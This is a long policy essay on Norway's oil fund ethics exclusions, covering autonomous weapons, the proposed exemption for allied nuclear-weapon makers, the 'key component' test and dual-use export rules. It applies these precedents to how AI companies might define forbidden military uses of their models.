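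The ICRC published its position in May 2021, a month after the Norwegian refusal. Under its definition, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore doesn't choose the specific target and may not know when or where the weapon will strike. A landmine nearly fits this definition, since it goes off when something heavy enough presses on it.

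These definitions agree on the central fact that the machine makes the final selection, but they cover too much for an exclusion list. For decades, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor would be too slow. Few people want to forbid those. The Pentagon allows autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, for many systems, approval by senior officials.

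The ICRC recommends banning two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful under limits on their targets, on where and for how long they operate, and on whether civilians are present. These rules would generally permit a ship's missile defence but ban a drone that hunts soldiers by their shape. The lack of a usable definition is therefore no longer a good reason to leave autonomous weapons off a list of prohibitions. Norway could adopt the ICRC's second ban almost word for word.

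The claim that nobody had used such weapons was already doubtful in 2021. In March of that year a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones, which their makers had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had attacked anyone by themselves. Since the 1990s Israel had sold the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. Much of the automation in the war in Ukraine is more limited. A pilot chooses a target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch when jamming cuts the link. This counts as semi-autonomous under the American definition.

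Lack of use was in any case a weak reason for the refusal. The fund's criterion covers companies that develop weapons as well as those that produce them, and states banned blinding lasers in 1995 before armies had fielded them in any numbers. The argument that a weapon without a record has no "normal use" to judge had some force when the robots were imaginary, but it has much less now that they exist.

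The government's best remaining argument for waiting is that international talks are under way. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and a group of governmental experts has worked on them since 2017. In 2023 the group received a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, by consensus, in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The chair's draft text describes the weapons much as the Pentagon and the ICRC do. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was good enough to start negotiations.

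The CCW process requires consensus, so any member can block it, and Russia has long opposed a binding treaty. The General Assembly can act without consensus, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But its resolutions are not binding. The review conference could not by itself put a ban into force either, because a new CCW protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it. In December 2026, therefore, there is no treaty basis for listing autonomous weapons. The European approach would not list them for that reason, but Norway's could, because Norway listed cluster munitions without a treaty.

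### The proposed exemption for allied nuclear weapons

While one proposed exclusion is pending, the existing one for producers of nuclear weapons may be narrowed. On 15 October 2026 a committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, delivered its review of the fund's ethics, NOU 2026: 11. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the university of one committee member, summarises the proposal. The fund would still exclude producers of nuclear weapons unless they are based in a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that is allied with Norway.

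Only the United States, Britain and France qualify. China meets the first condition but not the second, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty. *Argumentasjonsnotat 2025* (2025), a campaign briefing from ICAN Norway, lists the companies that the fund has excluded over nuclear weapons. They include Boeing, General Dynamics, Honeywell and the British company BAE Systems, all of which could return. Airbus is also on the list, but its parent company has its legal seat in the Netherlands, which is not a nuclear-weapon state. A literal reading might therefore keep Airbus out, even though France depends on it for missiles.

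The committee gave security reasons in its press release, quoted in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026): the situation in Europe has changed, Norway is rearming, NATO's nuclear umbrella matters more, and the companies that would return make weapons Norway needs for its own protection. Gjedrem went further when he presented the report, calling it "ethical to produce nuclear weapons" as long as producers stay within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers* by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN).

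Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, who used to lead NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on its allies' nuclear weapons while its oil fund cannot own the companies that make the deterrent credible. Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party told reporters it was meaningless to shun British, French and American companies from which Norway buys equipment, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026).

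Grete Herlofson, secretary general of the Norwegian Red Cross, objected that investing would signal to the world that these weapons are acceptable, and she called that signal deadly. *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, a report from the Norwegian trade union confederation LO, had already argued that the state's role in defence policy should stay separate from the fund's role as a responsible investor. On this view, there is no paradox when a government relies for protection on a weapon it could not persuade its allies to give up, yet declines to profit from it.

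The sharpest criticism concerns the criterion itself. Tobacco, cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines would all stay on the list. Nyhus, a commentator at the public broadcaster NRK, reports that nuclear weapons are supposedly different because they only lie in storage, while armies use mines and cluster bombs. Nyhus replies that a stored warhead deters only if the enemy believes someone might fire it.

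The two sides read "normal use" differently. One takes it to mean what usually happens to a nuclear weapon, which is that it sits in a silo or a submarine and serves as a threat. The other takes it to mean what the weapon does when someone uses it as designed, which is destroy a city. The second reading fits the rest of the list better. Most mines also lie still and keep people away, but Norway excludes their makers because of what happens when one goes off.

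The security argument is also weaker for an investor than it first appears, because selling shares in Boeing or BAE takes no warheads away from NATO. Through the exclusion, Norway loses some investment return and faces some embarrassment with allies. These are real drawbacks, and the Mestad committee had already observed that exclusions historically weakened the fund's return, but they don't endanger the country.

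The exemption is still a proposal. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre promised a consultation, and the government intends to send parliament a white paper in the spring of 2027. The Conservatives are sympathetic, but the Liberals called the idea "enormously problematic", and two left-wing parties whose votes Labour needs for its budget reject it. In the meantime, temporary guidelines keep the same criteria, according to *Årsmelding 2025*, the annual report of the Council on Ethics (Etikkrådet), although the Council no longer recommends exclusions.

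### Whether a list can depend on who holds the weapon

The Gjedrem exemption would make the result of a product-based criterion depend on where the company is based and which alliance Norway belongs to. If two firms made identical warheads, the fund might be allowed to own only one of them.

The best defence is that international law already treats holders differently. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons for now and denies them to everyone else, so a list that separates France from North Korea follows an existing legal line. But the treaty deals with possession. It is not evidence that a French warhead would kill fewer civilians than a Chinese one, and it obliges France to work towards disarmament. It also can't explain why France is exempt and China isn't, since both have the same legal status. That exemption comes from the alliance condition, which is based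 on Norwegian foreign policy.

The reason for banning a weapon determines whether the ban can make exceptions based on who holds it. If a weapon is forbidden because nobody could use it humanely, exempting allies contradicts that reason. If the worry is that some governments would use it recklessly, the holder does matter, but the rule then belongs with customer tests and needs evidence about how each government behaves. Being an ally is not such evidence, since armies of allied states have bombed hospitals and schools.

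An exemption for allies also encourages other governments to make their own, because any government can describe its arsenal as defensive and its allies as responsible. AI companies will face more pressure to grant such exemptions than investors do, because their home government may be both their regulator and their largest military customer. A company that forbids a use for everyone can refuse its own army without implying distrust, but it can't do so once it has made exceptions for armies it trusts.

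The exemption suggests one honest way to revise a list. If security really requires a weapon that the list forbids, its writers can remove the entry and defend the change in public. This would have been harder for the Gjedrem committee, because removing the entry would also have opened the fund to Chinese warhead makers.

### Candidate entries for AI

Help with developing biological and chemical weapons is the easiest use to forbid, since treaties ban these weapons for every member state. Many toxic chemicals and dangerous microbes also have peaceful uses, so the treaties ban them according to their purpose. A laboratory may hold a pathogen to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. AI companies face the same problem and can write their rules the same way, but they will still need to judge individual cases, because an army's defensive research can look much like weapons development.

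The next candidate for an outright ban is weapons that select and attack people without a person choosing the target. The accountability argument supports this ban, and the ICRC's wording makes it workable. No treaty specifically prohibits these weapons, so an AI company that adopts the ban is taking a moral position and should be prepared to defend it as one. A useful ban would also cover adapting a model to control such a weapon. How much a smaller contribution should count depends on which components are considered key.

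AI-assisted targeting as a whole does not belong on the list of forbidden uses. A model that ranks several thousand sites for an army can help officers avoid a school as well as find a missile battery, so its normal use doesn't violate humanitarian principles. The danger comes from hurried reviewers or outdated databases, which depend on the army. Domestic mass surveillance is not a weapon, and the law of armed conflict hardly covers it, so a company that wants to forbid it has to rely on national law and public rejection, which vary between countries.

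The most widely supported prohibition is on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. No treaty makes these commitments binding.

American law only partly restricts the use of AI in nuclear launches. The defence authorisation act for 2025 declares it United States policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it attaches no penalty. A stricter bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, would have denied federal money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that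 Congress.

The nuclear states themselves accept the principle, so a company can refuse this use to every customer without taking a side on deterrence. The Norwegian dispute over owning shares in warhead makers doesn't affect that refusal.

An outright ban is hard to word. An entry that forbids AI to "decide" on a nuclear launch would still allow a model that combines satellite and radar data and reports an incoming attack. A president might then have a few minutes to respond, with little information besides that report. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, a reason for doubt that did not depend on the satellite system. A better entry would forbid any model to order a launch, recommend one, or serve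 as the only source of warning of an attack.

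## Deciding whether a part counts as a key component of a weapon

A ban on a weapon covers companies that make the whole weapon, but most arms companies make parts. In 2005, as far as Norway's Council on Ethics knew, only government-owned plants made nuclear warheads and the uranium or plutonium inside them. A ban that covered only warheads would have left Norway's oil fund free to invest in almost every private company that worked on nuclear weapons.

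The Norwegian parliament had therefore decided that the fund should also avoid companies that make "key components" of nuclear weapons. Over the next two decades, the Council worked out company by company which parts were key. These cases are a good guide to how a component test works in practice.

### Missiles and their upkeep

The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation on exclusion* (2005) treats a missile as a key component of a nuclear weapon if the missile's only purpose is to deliver nuclear warheads. A subsidiary of the French company Safran made thrusters for one such missile, the submarine-launched M51, so the Council recommended excluding Safran.

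Boeing's case was less obvious because the company was working on an existing missile, the American land-based Minuteman III. It was renewing the missile's guidance system under a contract worth over a billion dollars, and it also supplied equipment that connected launch sites to command centres. The Minuteman dates from the 1960s, and contractors had kept it in service by replacing its engines, guidance and communications. The Council regarded this as a "continuous production process", equivalent to making the original components.

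The criterion did not cover some work. A company could maintain the buildings at a warhead plant if it took no other part in production. It could also service a warship that carried nuclear weapons, and unload and transport the weapons during that work. The Council considered this too remote from making them. Ships and aircraft that could also carry conventional weapons fell under the exemption for dual-use products.

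Airbus, then called EADS, was prime contractor for the M51. It also owned 37.5% of MBDA, a joint venture that made the ASMP-A, a French nuclear missile launched from aircraft. Norway had already excluded EADS over cluster munitions. In 2006 EADS wrote that it no longer owned any of the firm that made them and that a false association with cluster bombs could hurt its reputation in Norway. It called its part in the two nuclear programmes "unquestionable". The Council on Ethics accepted both statements and kept the exclusion on nuclear grounds.

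### How submarines came to count

General Dynamics builds the American submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The fund excluded it in 2005 for making cluster munitions, not for the submarines. The company had stopped making cluster munitions by December 2018, and in *Tilrådning om å oppheve utelukkelsen av General Dynamics Corp* (2018), the Council (Etikkrådet) found no remaining ground for exclusion. The Council had classed submarines as dual-use since 2005 because they can also carry conventional weapons.

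The Danish pension fund MP Pension had reached the opposite conclusion about the same company. Its *Eksklusionsbeslutning* (2012) excluded General Dynamics for building and converting Ohio-class submarines, which carry Trident nuclear missiles.

The Danish view eventually prevailed in Norway. The American navy's ballistic-missile submarines exist only to hide at sea with nuclear missiles so that the United States can retaliate after an attack. In 2020 the Mestad committee, which reviewed the fund's ethics, argued that a submarine built only for this purpose is an integral part of a nuclear weapons system. The Council on Ethics' *Consultation NOU 2020* (2020) welcomed the clarification and admitted that the boundary had been difficult to draw. In 2021 the government agreed to cover platforms that can only be used for nuclear weapons.

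In April 2024 the Council recommended excluding General Dynamics, in which the fund held shares worth NOK 7.2 billion. Etikkrådet's *Tilrådning om å utelukke General Dynamics Corp fra Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2024) relied mainly on the company's role as prime contractor for the new Columbia-class submarines. Its shipbuilding subsidiary was due to do about 78% of the construction. The same day the Council on Ethics (2024) recommended excluding Larsen & Toubro for its part in building India's strategic submarines. Norges Bank announced both exclusions on 5 September.

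Larsen & Toubro built the hull of India's first submarine for launching nuclear missiles. In its brochure *Defence Shipbuilding*, the company denies making nuclear weapons or customising delivery systems for them. The denial holds only if the hull of such a submarine is not part of a delivery system, a position Norway no longer accepts.

Between 2018 and 2024, Norway started to classify particular classes of submarine instead of submarines in general, although the submarines themselves had not changed. A Columbia-class boat has one use, even though submarines as a category have many. This matters for AI because "language model" is as broad a category as "submarine", but a particular version of a language model may have one customer and one job.

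### Essential and tailor-made

The Council had found that necessity alone could not define "key". In its 2015 annual report, which KLP quotes, it explained that adaptation alone did not work either, because a rule against every specially made part would catch the makers of small components, whom the drafters had meant to exclude.

The Mestad committee proposed defining a key component as one that is both "designed, developed, produced or adapted for use solely in a nuclear weapon" and critical for the weapon's functioning and use. The pension company KLP adopted this definition in 2021. Commercial screening firms such as Sustainalytics, which sell fund managers lists of companies to avoid, similarly consider whether a part is tailor-made for the weapon and whether it is essential to the weapon's lethal use.

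The table gives a nuclear example and an AI example for each combination. The AI examples all concern one imaginary weapon, a drone that hunts people without anyone choosing the target. The dummy missile is also imaginary.

| | Tailor-made for the weapon | Not tailor-made |
|---|---|---|
| **Essential** | Rocket motor for the Minuteman III; vision model trained and compressed to guide the drone | Rafale fighter, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons; unmodified commercial vision model in the drone |
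| **Not essential** | Dummy missile for training crews; chatbot trained on the drone's repair manuals | Upkeep of buildings at a warhead plant; chatbot in the drone maker's personnel office |

Only the examples in the top left cell are key components.

Tritium shows how a substance with ordinary civilian uses can also be an essential part of a weapon. This radioactive form of hydrogen is used in self-luminous exit signs and in nuclear warheads. The American engineering company Fluor led a joint venture that ran the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where staff extracted tritium from inactive warheads and processed it for active ones. Half of any supply of tritium decays in 12.3 years, so a warhead loses about a quarter of its tritium in five years and needs regular refills.

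KLP's *Decision to exclude Fluor Corporation and Huntington Ingalls Industries from investment* (2015) also treats the tritium as tailor-made, because the venture mixed it with deuterium, another form of hydrogen, in a ratio meant only for military use, and there was no sign that the venture sold tritium to civilians.

The Mestad committee's definition required that a component be "solely" for nuclear weapons. KLP's own list of exceptions omits "solely", so a dual-use component loses its exemption if someone adapts it for a nuclear weapon and it is critical to that weapon. KLP also presumes that its rule covers a vessel whose primary purpose is to deliver a banned weapon, even if the vessel has other important functions.

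Some investors measure income instead. Don't Bank on the Bomb (2018), a campaign that tracks investment in nuclear-weapon makers, reports that the Islamic investment firm Azzad Asset Management excluded companies that earned more than 5% of their income from weapons of mass destruction. This share is easy to calculate, but a large conglomerate can help run a warhead plant and stay well under 5%. An AI company with a big civilian business would also stay under the limit, however much a weapon depended on its model.

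### Parts that another company could supply

"Essential" could mean that the weapon needs a part of this kind, or that it needs this particular company's part. Companies have an interest in the second meaning, because most have competitors that could supply a similar part, so their own would not count as essential.

The Council did not make the lack of a competitor a condition for exclusion. In 2013 the British company BAE Systems beat Northrop Grumman to the lead contract for maintaining the Minuteman III, so the American air force could manage without either one, but Norway excluded both. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Norway's Government Pension Fund Divests from General Dynamics and Larsen & Toubro* quotes the Council's recommendation, which describes Larsen & Toubro as the only company in India with the technology and equipment for its submarine work. The Council mentioned this when explaining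 why the company would probably continue the work.

This is the better reading. If having a competitor excused a supplier, every supplier in a competitive market could point to the others, and nobody would be responsible for the weapon. A refusal may do little good if a rival steps in the next day, but that doesn't change what the company would be contributing if it accepted.

For AI, the right comparison is therefore with the same weapon without any developer's model of that kind. Even if Palantir can swap one language model for another in Maven, Maven may still depend heavily on having one.

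### Upkeep, testing and integration

BAE defended its Minuteman contract by telling KLP that it covered launch platforms and not the missiles. KLP rejected this argument in *Decision to exclude BAE Systems from investment* (2015) because the platforms were tailor-made for the Minuteman, whereas a fighter plane can carry many different weapons.

BAE told the Council on Ethics that it was not responsible for designing any upgrades. The Council's *Recommendation to exclude BAE Systems plc from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2016) found that this was not decisive, since a company can produce something that others have developed. BAE's job was "systems engineering and integration", which means coordinating the many pieces of work that go into a complex product. The Council considered this work a key role in producing the missile.

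A Honeywell subsidiary maintained the instruments that recorded simulated nuclear detonations at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, work that included calibration and software development. Honeywell made no part of a warhead there, but the Council held in 2005 that any form of testing is crucial to developing nuclear weapons.

KLP goes further than the Council's early cases by counting support services in general, including storage and repair. In 2021 it excluded the American contractor KBR, which the air force had hired to analyse the Minuteman's reliability and safety and recommend improvements.

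A company that maintains the plumbing at a warhead factory serves the site, while one that calibrates the test instruments helps make the warhead work. This distinction applies fairly well to AI. An AI company that helped an army test a forbidden weapon's software, retrained the model after failures and delivered regular updates would still be responsible even if someone else had built the first version.

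### Joint ventures, purchases and grounds that lapse

Large weapons projects often belong to several companies. When the Council examined MBDA in 2005, BAE owned 37.5% and the Italian company Finmeccanica 25%. The Council couldn't tell whether either had worked on the French missile, but it decided that this didn't matter because both were active owners. It took a similar view of Lockheed Martin and Jacobs, which each owned a third of the company that ran Britain's warhead establishment.

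The present guidelines cover companies that develop or produce key components "themselves or through entities they control". This could be a stricter test than active ownership, since a quarter of the shares seldom gives control. The difference will matter a lot for AI, because large technology companies own minority stakes in model developers. If active ownership is enough, an investor could exclude a cloud company because a developer it partly owns supplies a forbidden weapon, but under a control test the investor usually could not.

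The fund can also exclude a company for weapons work it took over by buying another company. It excluded the rocket-motor maker GenCorp in 2007 for its work on the Minuteman and Trident missiles. GenCorp later became Aerojet Rocketdyne, which the defence company L3Harris bought. L3Harris did not answer the Council on Ethics' questions, but the Council's *Recommendation to exclude L3Harris Technologies Inc from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2023) found the company's own website sufficient evidence that the Trident work had continued and that L3Harris was also developing motors for Sentinel, the Minuteman's successor.

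The reason for excluding a company can also lapse. Norway excluded Honeywell in January 2006 for its work at White Sands. Honeywell later gave the Council an overview of its business, and the Council concluded that this work had apparently stopped. But Honeywell also confirmed that it was a partner in the Savannah River tritium venture. KLP's *Decision to maintain the exclusion of Honeywell International Inc* (2018) recounts that the company remained excluded because of that venture instead.

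Honeywell sold its share of the venture to its partners, Fluor and Huntington Ingalls, in July 2023 (Edwards, 2023). The replacement ground for excluding Honeywell therefore seems to no longer apply either, yet a 2025 list of the fund's exclusions still gave tritium as the reason. Honeywell also runs the government's Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear parts for American warheads, so the fund may well have a third ground. If so, the fund should state it, because its guidelines are meant to be forward-looking and a company can't correct or contest a reason that no longer applies.

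AI companies will face this problem more often because they replace their models every few months. A decision about a military contribution should name the model version and the job it covers, and should expire when either changes.

### Alleged nuclear producers that the fund kept

ICAN Norway, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, argues that the fund has applied its own criterion too loosely. The group's 2025 briefing, *Atomvåpen og de etiske retningslinjene for investeringer i oljefondet*, lists seven nuclear-weapon producers in which the fund still held shares on 1 January 2025. The holdings were worth about NOK 43 billion, four-fifths of it in the American company RTX and the British company Rolls-Royce.

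Campaigners do draw the boundary more widely. When the fund excluded several nuclear companies in 2018, Susi Snyder of Don't Bank on the Bomb objected to investment in "any type of nuclear weapons associated company". Association is a much broader criterion than making a key component. But the work of several of the seven looks a lot like that of excluded companies, so the wider definition can't be the whole explanation.

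Thales supplies parts and technology for French nuclear missiles. The Council on Ethics knew this in 2005, when it cited a report that named Thales as a subcontractor on the M51 missile. Its *Recommendation to reverse the exclusion of Thales SA* later advised lifting the company's exclusion for cluster munitions. This fits a rule the Council described in 2015, which was to look at the companies that finished the missile or made its engines and not to pursue every subcontractor. KLP relies on the Council's reading of "key component", but it found in 2021 that Thales qualified for exclusion. It also excluded the aircraft maker Dassault because Dassault controlled almost 30% of the votes in Thales.

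According to ICAN Norway, RTX makes communication systems for use in nuclear war and launch equipment for Sentinel. In 2015 the Council said that guidance, navigation and communication systems could well be key components. It had not recommended excluding their makers because it could get little information about the systems and found it too hard to judge how far a maker had adapted them.

This is difficult to reconcile with Boeing, which the fund had excluded for this kind of work. The Council seems to have changed course again in 2024, when it concluded that General Dynamics delivers key components for Britain's new Dreadnought-class submarines because it supplies their fire-control systems. A fire-control system helps a crew prepare and launch its missiles, and much of it is computing. This conclusion is probably the closest precedent for treating a piece of software as a key component,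 though the Council's main ground was the American shipbuilding.

Rolls-Royce makes the propulsion system for the Dreadnought class. The fund had no reason to exclude the company for this work before 2021, when Norway first counted submarines of this type. KLP's 2021 categories expressly include propulsion for platforms built to launch nuclear weapons. Rolls-Royce could reply that it also makes reactors for attack submarines, which carry no nuclear missiles. Its case therefore depends on how much the Dreadnought reactor differs from those.

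Leidos's absence from Norway's exclusions is harder to explain. The company part-owns the operator of two American nuclear-weapons plants, Y-12 and Pantex. Its position looks much like that of Fluor, Lockheed Martin and Jacobs, all of which Norway excluded. Leidos's stake may be too small to count as control, or the Council may not have considered the case yet.

Leonardo, formerly Finmeccanica, returned to the fund along with BAE after MBDA stopped making the ASMP-A. Leonardo still owns a quarter of MBDA. According to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Airbus Group*, MBDA now has French contracts to develop the missile's successor, and Norway's criterion covers development as well as production.

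The Council usually publishes no reasoning about companies it never recommends excluding. Some of the seven may have been about to be excluded. The Council on Ethics' *Work under the various criteria* records that it recommended excluding two more makers of key nuclear components in 2025, but does not name them. In general, though, timing and scarce information seem to explain the fund's choices better than any principle.

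The Council had to judge from outside how far a guidance system had been adapted. An AI company that adapts its own model can't rely on that practical excuse, because it knows what it changed and for whom.

### When a model is essential

The component test can lead to an outright refusal only if the weapon or use is already forbidden. Ranking possible targets is not a forbidden use, so a ranking model can't be a key component of one, however heavily an army relies on it. The two questions still help the company judge how closely it would contribute to the strikes, which affects how much it needs to know about the customer.

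To decide whether a model is a key component of a forbidden weapon, the company can consider whether the weapon would still work without any model of that kind. A drone that has to recognise people after its radio link fails is useless without a vision model, but it would still fly without the chatbot that drafted its manuals.

Planning systems rarely fail so completely without the model, but they become slower or need more staff. With Maven's help, a small team in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a far larger targeting cell. The corps could in theory have done the work manually, but few armies have that many trained people to spare. A company should therefore compare what the force can do with the model to what it could really do without it, in the same war and at the same pace. An exercise without the model would give a more reliable answer than argument.

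### When a model is tailor-made

The precedents concern motors, submarines and gas, so they apply to models by analogy. Some of the analogies are close.

The tritium case is the guide for training on military data, since an ordinary ingredient became a military product because of how the venture mixed it. What the data trains the model to do matters more than who owns the data. A model trained on the army's travel rules is an office tool, and a company with complicated travel rules could buy much the same thing. A model trained on labelled drone footage to pick out soldiers has no comparable civilian market.

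KLP counted the lack of civilian customers as evidence that the tritium was a military product. A government-only version of an AI model is weaker evidence, because it may be the ordinary model running on a classified network, with no changes to fit it to a weapon. The company should compare what the government and ordinary versions can do.

A company may leave the model itself unchanged and only switch off the restrictions that make it refuse certain requests. Hardware has no good equivalent. If the civilian version refuses to help choose people to attack, an army that gets a version without that refusal has something nobody else can buy. Removing a restriction should count as tailoring when that restriction prevented the forbidden use. Letting intelligence analysts summarise reports about explosives is a much smaller change.

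An army may want a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stored on a drone so that the drone works without a connection. An unmodified model doesn't become tailor-made for a weapon by being installed on it, just as an ordinary computer chip doesn't when someone puts it in a missile. Compressing the model to fit the drone's processor, or tuning it to the drone's cameras, does adapt it. A copy on board is also strong evidence that the weapon needs the model. It usually means that the supplier can no longer withdraw the model or see how the army uses it.

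Sending engineers to integrate the model is the factor with the strongest precedent. A company whose engineers connect a model to a forbidden weapon may say that it designed neither the weapon nor the upgrade. BAE made that argument about the Minuteman, and the Council rejected it. Engineers who set up a chatbot for the same army's payroll office are more like the people who maintained buildings at a warhead plant.

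Sometimes the developer does none of this, and an integrator or the army adapts the model later. Whoever adapts it then makes the key component, and the developer is more like a firm that sold ordinary tritium. That defence is weaker if the developer knew the purpose and supplied special tools or advice.

Taken literally, the Mestad committee's word "solely" would exempt almost every model. A vision model trained to find soldiers from the air could, with a little more training, count deer for a park ranger. KLP's approach to submarines works better because it classifies a vessel by its primary purpose, even if the vessel has other functions. If a company trained a version of the model to find soldiers and delivered it for a drone that hunts them, that version should not be exempt because it could also count deer.

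## Handling products that serve both civilians and armed forces

Much of what AI companies supply to armies is the same product they sell to everyone else. For example, the same chatbot could fill in travel forms for a sergeant or a sales representative. The component tests generally exempt such dual-use products unless someone adapts the products for military use. Nearly every general-purpose model could qualify for that exemption, so its limits matter more for AI than they did for aircraft or chemicals.

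### Norway's exemption and the exception to it

In 2020, the Council on Ethics told Norway's finance ministry that making a product with several uses, one of them nuclear, had never been a ground for exclusion from the country's oil fund. The Mestad committee wanted to keep this rule but thought the fund might need "certain exceptions" if more and more systems came to have several purposes. As a starting point for choosing those exceptions, it offered its definition of a key component, which must be critical to a nuclear weapon and made or adapted solely for one.

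Read literally, the committee's exception removes nothing from the dual-use exemption, because a part with only one use never qualified for it.

The Council on Ethics understood the exception to cover products that are much more likely to end up in nuclear weapons through "unintentional use" because they have several purposes. The quote is from an unofficial translation, and "unintentional" presumably means that the maker did not intend the use. The pension company KLP, which leaves out the word "solely", instead stops exempting a critical part once someone adapts it for the weapon.

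Suppose a firm makes a radiation-resistant chip for satellites, and a builder of nuclear missiles could use it too. The committee's wording exempts the chip. KLP would exempt it until someone modified it for the missile. Under the Council's reading, it could lose the exemption without any modification if wide civilian sales made it much easier for missile builders to get. Only the Council's reading covers products that are dangerous because they are versatile, a common complaint about AI models. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to estimate the risk. Outsiders may wait a long time to see how the Council on Ethics would do this, since it does not publish its new risk assessments under the temporary guidelines.

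Often nobody outside the armed force knows whether a product's main purpose is the forbidden one. In 2021 KLP examined China Shipbuilding Industry, whose subsidiary builds two types of submarine that can apparently launch nuclear missiles. KLP thought this was probably their primary purpose and, though unsure, excluded the company because it judged the risk too high. The Council had earlier decided the other way in a similarly uncertain case about guidance systems. Secrecy makes such doubt common in military AI, so a company needs to decide in advance whether an unclear case counts for or against the customer.

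The Dutch peace organisation PAX raised a different objection in its comments on the Mestad report. In its experience, anything specifically designed for military purposes starts out as a military product and becomes dual-use only if civilian uses grow more common, as happened with some sensors. General-purpose models have mostly moved from civilian to military use instead. PAX's argument still applies to them if each adapted version counts as a new product, because a version that a company trains for an army would then start out as a military product, even though it is based on a civilian chatbot.

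Strict critics of the fund also accept some exemptions. In its submission to the Gjedrem committee, ICAN (2026) counted dual-use technology among the products of nuclear-weapon companies if its makers had specifically designed it for nuclear delivery systems, but not if it could merely be adapted or configured for nuclear war.

Norway applies stricter rules to its exporters than to its fund. *Norwegian exports of defence-related products in 2024* (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes controls meant to stop dual-use items from contributing to weapons of mass destruction. In November 2024 Norway also began requiring licences for certain emerging technologies with civilian and military uses. The two policies are compatible because the state can require licences for many products and still approve most sales, whereas exclusion from the fund applies to the whole company.

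### The American test: catch, then release

American export rules rely heavily on the phrase "specially designed". The current definition took effect in October 2013, and exporters apply it in two steps.

The first step catches many items. An item is specially designed if its development gave it the particular properties responsible for the performance described on a control list. A part or a piece of software is also caught if it is for use in or with a listed item, so the step covers a screw for a fighter jet and a program that runs on one.

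The second step releases parts and software that meet any one of six conditions. Two of these have little to do with AI models: the government has already ruled that the item needs no such control, or it is a simple thing such as a screw, spring or washer. The other four can apply to software:

- It has the same function and performance as software already in production for an unlisted product.
- Its developers knew that it would work with both listed and unlisted products.
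- They developed it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
- They developed it for unlisted or only lightly controlled products.

The last three conditions depend on what the developers knew at the time. Exporters must prove this with documents from the period, such as contracts, design papers, marketing plans or patent applications, so a company can't invent a civilian purpose after the sale.

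An ordinary language model should pass easily as general-purpose software. The test is good at separating a screw from a missile part, but its condition about mixed use is weak because it partly rewards record-keeping. A developer that plans from the start to sell a targeting tool to both a mining company and an army can document that plan, and might obtain a release that a competitor with poorer records would not.

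Release does not by itself permit a sale, because other American rules restrict exports to certain military users and countries whatever the item is. Helping a foreign army to use or modify a weapon on the munitions list can also require approval as a "defence service", even if the software itself needs none.

### The European catch-all

The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 also starts from a list of items that exporters need authorisation to export. Article 4 adds a catch-all for dual-use items not on the list. This catch-all is much narrower than a control on all military end uses, though people often describe it that way.

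The catch-all covers unlisted items in three situations: use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them; use as parts for military goods that left the EU illegally; and "military end use" in a country under an arms embargo. Military end use here means building the item into goods on a military list, or using it to develop, produce or maintain them.

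The national authority can require authorisation by informing the exporter that an item is or may be intended for one of these uses. An exporter that knows of such a use without being told must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may extend the reporting duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion. An exporter can therefore benefit from not knowing about a use, but only until the authority informs it.

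Relying on embargoes is questionable. The Norwegian government's *Verdier og ansvar* (2020), the full Mestad report, rejected a similar proposal to exclude from the oil fund companies that sold weapons to countries to which Norwegian firms could not sell them. The public list then covered 17 states. It included Iraq and Afghanistan, although Norway was giving both military assistance, but not Syria. It also omitted the states fighting in Yemen, though Norway was refusing licences for them. The committee concluded that embargoes serve several foreign policy aims and are a poor guide to who breaks the law of war.

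A separate article of the EU regulation covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items, meaning those specially designed for covert monitoring of people through their data, when the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It could apply to an AI company that adapted a model to search intercepted calls, even if the customer wasn't under an embargo.

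### The chemical test: any substance, judged by purpose

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a harder version of the dual-use problem, because industry uses poisons in large quantities. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Banning a fixed list of chemicals would have closed factories and failed to cover new poisons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research, protection against chemical attack, law enforcement, and military uses that don't rely on poisoning people. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, a name unconnected with general-purpose AI. Inspectors use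 the convention's lists of chemicals to decide where to look, but the lists don't define the ban.

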